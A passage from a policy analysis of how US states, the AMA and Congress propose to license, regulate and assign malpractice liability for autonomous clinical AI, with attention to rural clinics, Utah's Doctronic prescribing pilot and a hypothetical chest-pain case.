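- **The deadline.** The state has 90 days to decide on an application. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a two-year provisional licence on its own sworn statement.
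- **The performance test.** To move to a full licence, the service must perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".
- **Limits on regulators.** A rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board that the governor appoints. No other licensing board may restrict reliance on these services.
- **Liability.** The bill caps non-economic damages, such as those for pain, against companies in the provisional stage. The physician whom each company names as medical director is not automatically liable for the AI's output.

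The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would give patients some protection. Under the bill, a provider–patient relationship exists when an AI service treats someone who relies on it, so the company would owe that patient a duty of care. In Alabama's *Sampson* case, the claim against the software company failed partly because the company was not a health care provider. The bill also requires insurance equivalent to malpractice cover, informed consent and a right to human review.

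The automatic licence is much harder to defend. States with small licensing agencies and few technical staff are most likely to miss the deadline, and many rural states fit that description. A service that nobody in government had examined could then treat patients there. The damages cap would also affect patients unequally. A patient of working age can still claim lost wages in full, but a retired farmer has no wages to lose, so most of his claim may be for pain and disability, which the bill limits.

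The performance test applies the language of negligence law to a whole service. Unless the state tests the service separately on rural patients, it could pass on average and still do badly for them. The limit on other boards also affects ordinary clinics. If a nurse practitioner received advice from an AI provider that a patient with chest pain could go home, her nursing board could not adopt a rule against relying on that advice.

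A state cannot change federal device law by calling software a provider, so the developer would still need the FDA to authorise the software or continue to tolerate it.

Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. Much in the Iowa bill would depend on its definitions. It describes "advisory AI" as software whose suggestions inform a clinician, or a user directly, who is expected to decide what to do. The chest-pain tool fits that description. A chatbot that tells a patient to stay at home might also fit, if its maker says the patient was expected to make the decision. The idea is still under discussion at ALEC, a group that circulates conservative model laws, which has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* for its members to debate.

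### The AMA's alternative: authorising a function

In October the American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework for AI that takes over clinical tasks. Nonalgorithmic reports that, under the framework, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines this as permission for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", which is not a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

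Under the AMA's approach, a state might authorise Doctronic's software to renew a list of drugs, and the company would need new evidence before the software could also handle chest pain. Under the Cicero bill, the company would hold a provider's licence, and regulators would need a two-thirds vote to narrow what it does. Although the AMA has an obvious interest in keeping AI out of its members' profession, its approach fits the evidence better, because researchers test software on particular tasks, and good results on one task are weak evidence of performance on another.

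*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an intermediate scheme in which an AI system would hold a licence with a defined scope, be retested every year and receive local privileges from each health system, much as a physician does. The health system's committee could withdraw those privileges if the AI performed badly. A clinic with five employees would have to rely on a larger hospital's committee, in an arrangement similar to credentialing by proxy. The scheme would also need new federal powers. According to Penn LDI, one proposal calls for a national office of clinical AI oversight, and at least one bill in Congress would license AI to prescribe.

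### What other states have passed

Most state laws on medical AI are much narrower. Legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Manatt Health that Tanner cites. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. The main types differ in what they would require of a rural clinic.

| Type of rule | Examples | Effect on a rural clinic |
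|---|---|---|
| Telling patients | Texas requires practitioners to disclose AI used in diagnosis | The clinic needs a notice and a routine for giving it |
| Protected titles | Oregon bars software from using "nurse"; California bars wording that implies a licensed person | The clinic must check what a vendor's product calls itself |
| Limits on AI therapy | Illinois and Nevada | Software cannot replace a missing therapist |
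| Human review | A Mississippi bill | A clinician must approve AI output before using it |

The laws on disclosure and titles cost little and prevent confusion. Utah, for example, requires mental health chatbots to disclose at once that they are not licensed providers, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). In California, each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek a court order, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). This gives boards some power over companies they do not license.

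The American Medical Association lists Illinois, Nevada and Utah as the states that passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but bars software from conducting therapy. The ban protects people in crisis from a chatbot that may respond badly, but it also removes an option in counties with no therapist, and the law does nothing to bring therapists there.

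Unlike Utah's test, the Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1717* (2026), as introduced, would require a licensed clinician to approve any AI output that materially contributes to a diagnosis, treatment plan, order or note. It would also require a tamper-resistant log of who approved it. In the chest-pain case, the log would record that the nurse practitioner had accepted the "low risk" rating, but not whether she had any means of judging it. The Kenyan and Nigerian studies suggest that approval alone catches only some errors.

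Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not succeeded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Senator Ted Cruz has separately proposed letting developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. As of November 2026 there was no comprehensive federal framework, so clinics had to follow their own state's rules.

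### When the service crosses a state line

American licensing law depends on where the patient is, and no interstate licensing compact covers software, so a waiver from one state is of little use in another. Utah's agreement covers Utah residents and pharmacists licensed in Utah. If a Utah resident working in Nevada for the winter asks Doctronic for a prescription renewal, Nevada's authorities could treat this as prescribing in Nevada without a licence, and Utah's agreement does not bind them. The company could pass the request to a physician with a Nevada licence, but it would then be running an ordinary telehealth service.

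A remote clinician who uses AI as a tool must follow the AI rules of each patient's state. A physician licensed in several states might have to tell a patient in Texas about the software and avoid using it for therapy with a patient in Illinois, but would not have to notify a patient in some other states. Following the strictest rule everywhere is the simplest solution, and telehealth companies will probably do so where the rules don't conflict.

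Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". If he is right, the differences between states will hurt most in thinly populated ones. His organisation develops common standards and so has a stake in them, but his argument is plausible because a company can spread the cost of compliance more easily over 30 million Texans than over 600,000 people in Wyoming.

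States could reduce the cost by accepting one another's evidence, as medical boards in the physician compact accept each other's checks of a doctor's training. Texas, Arizona and Delaware already have schemes for testing new products under relaxed rules, according to Hooper Lundy. But states would first have to agree on what counts as good enough. Anderson says nobody knows whether a sepsis algorithm should be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate.

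### Whether the alternative is really no care

The main argument for autonomous AI in rural areas is that it should be compared with the care people actually get, which is sometimes none. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The state's May memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients can wait weeks or months. A person who runs out of blood pressure tablets in that time may have a stroke. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicine, but faster renewals would prevent only some of these deaths because the estimate covers every reason, including cost, side effects and forgetting.

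The argument is weaker for renewals because patients have other options. Doctronic itself sells a video visit with a licensed physician for $39 and says it has more than 100 such physicians in Utah. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of most ongoing medicines, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. Many patients could therefore get a renewal without the software, though a remote physician costs more and takes longer, which can matter to someone without $39 or a free half hour. The software also requires an online account and a photograph, which excludes some of the people with the worst access to care.

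The board's objection about missed reassessment depends on how long the patient goes without seeing anyone. If a man's blood pressure has been stable for years, another 30 days of the same tablets is almost certainly safer than stopping them. But after three years of renewals without a blood test, his kidneys may have changed and the dose may now be harmful. The agreement limits the number of renewals without a visit, which is the right kind of safeguard. In its May memo, the office conceded that a full record matters most in long-term illness. It still recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and ask those who decline for their reasons. The office feared that a strict requirement would shut out rural patients and people with no regular doctor, but these patients' problems are also the least likely to be found any other way.

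The software also cannot examine patients. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot. A physician on a video call cannot measure it either, so this is partly an objection to remote care in general. The problem is easy to fix in towns that still have a pharmacy or a clinic, because someone there could take a reading before the software approves the renewal, but Utah's agreement does not require this.

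The objection most specific to rural care is that patients lack local help when something goes wrong. The software can pass a worrying case to a physician, but that physician is also far away. If an error with apixaban causes bleeding, a patient in Salt Lake City can reach an emergency department in minutes, but a patient ninety minutes from a hospital could die. Utah uses the same drug list for both. It could exclude the riskiest drugs for patients who live far from emergency care, though that would deny them a convenience city patients have. Alternatively, it could require a local clinic to agree to follow up with them.

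That clinic would need to know what the software had done. But the nurse practitioner who sees the bleeding patient may never have heard of Doctronic, and because of the agreement's exemption on medical records, she cannot count on getting an account of the software's questions to the patient before the renewal. Sending a summary to the patient's usual clinic after each renewal would cost the company very little.

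Utah could also test the "no care otherwise" argument directly by randomly offering eligible patients either an AI renewal or a free video visit. It could then compare how many in each group ran out of medicine, had a dangerous reaction or went to hospital, with separate results for remote counties. The pilot's current measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, cannot test that argument. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work, more than policy. For rural patients, that proof would have to include people who had no other way to get their prescription.

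## Autumn 2026: proposals to divide liability differently

Patients harmed in one of Utah's prescribing pilots can sue, but malpractice law has no special rule for software that acts before a clinician does. The state's AI office drafted such a rule in November 2026. The AMA and the chair of the US Senate's health committee had each published a proposal on clinical AI on 29 October. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

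Utah's draft, "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", gives the most detail on liability. The AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted it on 24 November for the legislature's 2027 session. It has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone", according to Nonalgorithmic, which quotes much of the text.

### Three classes of software and a definition of review

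The draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides.

| Class | What the software does | May it operate in Utah? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action without a provider's "affirmative decision" | Yes |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Only under an agreement with the state |
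| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Only under an agreement with the state |

For a review to be meaningful, a licensed professional must assess each output for that particular patient before the patient receives it, and must have the power to change or reject it. Five things do not count:

- checking a sample of the outputs
- checking an output after it has reached the patient
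- confirming only that the software ran or that a form is complete
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge each output

A doctor who signs AI-drafted prescriptions every few seconds would not be reviewing them under Utah's meaning of the term, while China's rules leave open whether this counts as review. Doctronic's plan to check 5–10% of renewals in its last phase would not count as review in Utah's sense either.

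Doctronic already has the required kind of agreement, which under the Utah Code can also reduce fines or give a company time to correct violations. The draft adds that no agreement may waive malpractice liability. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants must already submit their insurance policy and let the state try to break the product. The office also consults outside reviewers, including members of the relevant boards.

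The draft's prospects are uncertain. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that in 2026 White House pressure stopped another Utah bill, which would have imposed transparency duties and heavy fines on major AI companies. States have long regulated malpractice and hospital licensing, so this draft may meet less federal resistance.

### A presumption in the clinician's favour

Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acted on an output that turned out to be wrong, the court would presume that she had met the standard, provided that the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect hospitals or developers, for example in claims over how they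 chose, set up or monitored the tool.

The presumption may change less than it seems to, because a patient already has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care, usually with an expert witness. An expert who shows that a reasonable provider would have caught the error has shown much the same thing. The presumption could still help a clinician in a close case, because the judge might tell the jury that the law presumes in her favor.

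The Utah proposal could also change how clinicians behave. A clinician who follows a wrong output gets the presumption, but one who overrides a correct output apparently does not. Price and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the safest course was to give standard care whatever the tool advised. In Utah, it might become safer to follow the tool as long as nothing on the screen looks wrong.

The condition about what the system showed might lead clinics that want to protect their staff from claims to prefer less informative tools. If a tool lists its inputs and flags a missing blood test, the clinician has a chance to notice an error, and her defence is weaker if she misses it. She would have no such chance with a tool that displays only "low risk", but she might also have too little information for a meaningful review.

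### Full liability for whoever controls the system

The draft is much stricter about directive and autonomous systems. It treats whoever controls one as a health care provider, whom a patient can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone else with the authority or practical means to deploy, configure, direct, limit or switch off the system. The patient can recover the full amount from any one of them.

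In Alabama's *Sampson* case, the claim against the developer failed partly because the company was not a health care provider. Utah would abolish that defence for these systems. Full recovery would also be a sharp change for Utah, where each defendant normally pays only for its own share of the fault. If the developer went bankrupt, the other controllers would bear the loss, not the patient.

In return, a developer that the law treats as a provider could argue that Utah's cap on malpractice damages protects it too. The cap limits damages for pain and other non-economic losses to $450,000 in most claims.

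A provider is liable only for care below the standard, so provider status also does not create liability without fault. A court would have to decide whether to apply that standard to the software's decision, as though a clinician had made it, or to the company's design and monitoring. Under the first approach, a company could be liable for a bad decision even if it had built the system carefully. Under the second, the patient would have to find a mistake in the design or monitoring. Calling the company a provider suggests the first approach, but developers would surely argue for the second.

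The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is supposed to recommend changes in the law based on what it learns about how people use AI in the state. But Utah has little experience to draw on here, because by early November the Doctronic pilot had not reached the stage at which software acts first.

### The AMA's brief and its call for protection

The AMA's brief of 29 October builds on its earlier guidance about how organisations should use and govern clinical AI, according to Muoio (2026) in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*. It gives physicians, developers and deployers separate duties, depending on who has authority over a decision, who has the relevant information and who can prevent the harm. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from an AI tool when they control little of its development and deployment, as Vaidya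 (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief also opposes contract clauses that pass a developer's liability on to physicians.

The AMA had made a similar argument in 2024. Its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, objected to the Federation of State Medical Boards' policy on AI and said responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to limit the harm, Law360 reported. Economists have long argued the same about accidents in general. If the party that can prevent an injury most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a reason to prevent it.

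In November, according to Bettelheim, the AMA also called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA says hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product should be responsible for that product's harmful errors.

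The AMA's members would benefit directly from these laws. Asking for new legal protection goes further than the association's position in 2023, when it said that physicians' liability for AI should be limited and follow "current legal approaches" (HIT Consultant, 2023). The public also has an interest in the request. In a statement on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA said that worry about liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI. If they avoid a good tool, patients lose its benefits. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that called the physician's position "no-win", because physicians are expected to rely on opaque tools but are held fully accountable for the results.

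The October brief is easier to defend than the November request. Under the brief, physicians remain responsible for whatever they control. The protection requested in November could go further, depending on what "as intended" means. A physician might follow every instruction in the developer's manual and still overlook that the patient is grey and sweating.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because buyers can't easily find flaws in an opaque model. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and not to impose monitoring duties without regard to a product's risk. Bettelheim's article gives both positions but none from patients' lawyers, who would have a strong objection to the AMA's proposed protection for physicians. It would remove the defendant who is easiest to identify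 and most likely to have insurance, while in many states the developer still has a good defence. If the protection had covered the physicians in *Sampson*, and Alabama had not changed its law on developers, the family might have had nobody to sue.

### The chest-pain case under each proposal

If the clinic in the chest-pain case were in Utah and the draft had become law, the patient's lawyer could use the last item on the draft's list to argue that the tool was autonomous and the developer was liable as a provider, even though the tool looks assistive because nothing happens to the patient until the nurse practitioner decides. The argument would be that if the screen showed only "low risk", the nurse practitioner had too little information to judge the rating, so nobody gave it a meaningful review.

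The argument would probably fail, because the nurse practitioner did make an "affirmative decision". If it succeeded, the same product could be assistive in a city hospital where a cardiologist checks its ratings and autonomous in a clinic ninety minutes away. That would reflect the difference in danger quite well, but a developer could hardly know in advance which rules applied to each customer. The legislature could avoid the dispute by stating which class applies when a clinician makes the final decision but cannot check the advice.

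If the tool is assistive, the presumption would favour the nurse practitioner, but the patient could try to overturn it with the same expert evidence he would need under present law. The case would still depend largely on when the pain began.

The physician would claim the same presumption, but the patient could reply that the clinic had asked for an independent opinion. The presumption would not cover how the clinic chose and monitored the tool, but if the nurse practitioner was not negligent, the clinic would no longer be liable as her employer. The draft seems to add no new claim against the developer of an assistive tool, so the developer could still argue, as in *Sampson*, that the clinicians made the decision.

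Under the AMA's October brief, the physician would still be responsible for the advice, because the physician had the chance to ask when the pain started and the authority to recommend a transfer. The developer would be responsible for what it knew about the tool's accuracy with one blood test, and the clinic for how it chose the tool and instructed its staff. The same reasoning also fits the nurse practitioner, but the brief concerns physicians. If a state protected only physicians, she could become the only clinician the patient could sue.

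Patients could lose much of their compensation in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. For example, a patient might have losses of $1 million, and a jury might attribute half the fault to the developer, 30% to the physician and 20% to the nurse practitioner. If the developer has a complete defence and a new law protects the physician, the patient collects $200,000, from the nurse practitioner's insurer or the clinic's.

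### A rural hospital with no technical staff

The Utah draft would require a hospital to answer six questions in writing about every AI tool it runs. The state would enforce this through the facility's licence, so a free-standing clinic that needs no such licence might not be covered.

| Question | Difficulty for a small hospital |
|---|---|
| Which version is running? | The vendor may update the software automatically |
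| Which of the three classes is it? | The answer may depend on staffing as well as on the software |
| Which patients is it used on? | Little, if staff keep to the stated group |
| Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it? | Only one clinician may be on duty |
| Who is told when it fails? | Somebody has to notice the failure first |
| Who answers a legal claim? | The answer may lie in a vendor contract that no lawyer has read for the hospital |

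A hospital with 12 tools would have 72 answers to write. If each vendor updated its software four times a year, someone would have to record 48 new versions a year and check whether any other answers had changed. A manager with a spreadsheet and cooperative vendors could do this. It would be harder to meet the requirement that the hospital obtain information on how a predictive tool was built and how it performs before using it. Utah would put this duty on hospitals just as the federal rule HTI-5 ends the matching duty on vendors of certified record systems.

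The state could fix this fairly easily by requiring vendors to answer the technical questions once, in a public register that every hospital could use. Without a register, the hospital has to bargain with the vendor. Mello advises buyers to ask the developer to help with monitoring, promise to pay for its own errors, carry adequate insurance and remove disclaimers from its terms of service. A large health system can get such terms, but a law against the clauses that the AMA opposes would help a 15-bed hospital more than advice to negotiate.

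Mello also suggests assessing each tool by how likely it is to be wrong, how easily someone could catch the error, how much harm could follow and how easily an injured patient could obtain compensation. A hospital without technical staff could at least use the ease of catching errors and the potential harm to decide where to spend its time. For example, someone may notice an error in an AI-written note at the next visit, but a false "low risk" rating may go unnoticed until the patient has had a heart attack.

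The draft would also bar hospitals from making staff use a tool as a condition of employment. This would protect a nurse practitioner who distrusts the software and restrain managers who press staff to follow its recommendations. But it might also prevent a hospital from requiring the same assessment for every patient with chest pain.

#### The hospital as a controller

Configuring an assistive tool would not make a hospital a controller, because that rule covers only systems that act before review. For the other two classes, Nonalgorithmic notes that the text does not rule out treating a hospital as a controller. The wording seems to go further, since almost any hospital that runs a system has the practical ability to disable it. A critical access hospital that only entered its opening hours and referral numbers could then be liable for the full amount.

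Suppose an autonomous system injures a patient, the damages are $1 million and the developer has gone out of business with no insurance. The hospital would have to pay the full amount, even if its own settings did not contribute to the error. For the patient, that is better than an unpaid judgment, but it could close the only hospital in the county. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that health systems are already "deeply concerned" about AI agents in high-risk uses. This rule would give small health systems a good reason to refuse those agents.

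The legislature could hold a hospital fully liable only when the way it configured the system contributed to the injury, and require the developer to carry insurance for the rest. The hospital would still have a reason to configure the system carefully, without guaranteeing the debts of a company it cannot supervise.

### Medicare payment and the PATIENT AI Act

Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act for comment by 1 December, before its formal introduction. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would have Medicare test paying for software that carries out a clinical function independently. Utah would allow this kind of software only under an agreement.

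Medicare already pays for one such function, the automated retinal examination that IDx-DR introduced. A broader test could speed up adoption considerably, since few clinics will keep buying a service that no insurer covers. But unless Congress said otherwise, each state's law would still determine who compensates an injured patient, so the same service could carry full provider liability in Utah and very little in Alabama.

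Medicare could reduce the difference by refusing to pay a company that has no liability insurance, disclaims liability for malpractice in its terms of service or does not report serious errors. The test would also need special provision for rural clinics. Medicare pays a certified rural health clinic mainly a set rate for each visit with a practitioner, so the clinic might not be paid for a service that software performs alone.

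### Compulsory insurance and no-fault compensation

The AMA and the Cicero Institute disagree about whether AI should hold a provider's licence, but both want its makers to carry insurance. The Cicero Institute argues that defined liability and insurance requirements would give investors certainty. Compulsory insurance would also protect patients who win a judgment against a start-up, which may have few assets. An insurer might also demand test results that a small hospital could never obtain, and charge more for a tool that performs badly.

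But insurance pays only when the insured company is liable. The developer in *Sampson* was not liable, so its insurer would have owed the family nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore suits Utah's rule for controllers, but would do little for the chest-pain patient unless the law also made the developers of assistive tools easier to sue.

No-fault compensation pays patients for their injuries without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Sweden compensates patients this way for many injuries that an experienced professional could have avoided. The United States has had a federal fund for certain vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose. Developers could finance a similar fund for AI by paying a fee each time a clinician uses one of their tools.

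A hypothetical example illustrates the cost. Suppose that five in every 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack and that a tool misses 5% of those, or one patient in 400. If a tenth of the missed patients suffer harm that a prompt transfer would have prevented, and each of them receives $500,000, the fund needs $125 per use. If the tool misses 15%, the fund needs $375. A clinic that sees 100 such patients a year would face $12,500 or $37,500 in fees if the developer passed them on. A fee that rose with the error rate would reward developers for making better tools, but someone would first have to measure that rate in clinics like this one.

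The fund would also have to decide which injuries AI had caused. The chest-pain patient arrived with a diseased heart, and some of the damage might have occurred even with an immediate transfer. A no-fault scheme would spare him a dispute over whether the nurse practitioner was careless, but not one over how much of the damage a ninety-minute transfer by road would have prevented. The scheme might also treat patients unequally, since a patient whose clinician made the same mistake without software would get nothing from it. Sweden's scheme avoids this inequality because it covers health care in general.

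### If everyone did their duty

Suppose the nurse practitioner and the physician acted as competent professionals would, the clinic chose and monitored the tool properly, and the developer tested it carefully and disclosed its limits. The rating was still wrong, and an earlier transfer would have saved part of the patient's heart muscle.

| Rules | Who pays the patient? |
|---|---|
| Present US law | Nobody, unless a court treats the tool as a product and finds it defective |
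| Utah draft, assistive tool | The same as present law |
| Utah draft, system that acts before review | Possibly a controller, if the court holds the software's decision to a clinician's standard |
| AMA proposals | Nobody, unless a new law makes the developer liable without fault |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer, if the tool was defective despite its care |
| No-fault fund | The fund |

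Where nobody is liable, the patient's health insurer, if he has one, would cover most of his hospital bills, but he would bear the lost wages himself. At 58, he is too young for Medicare unless he already qualifies through disability.
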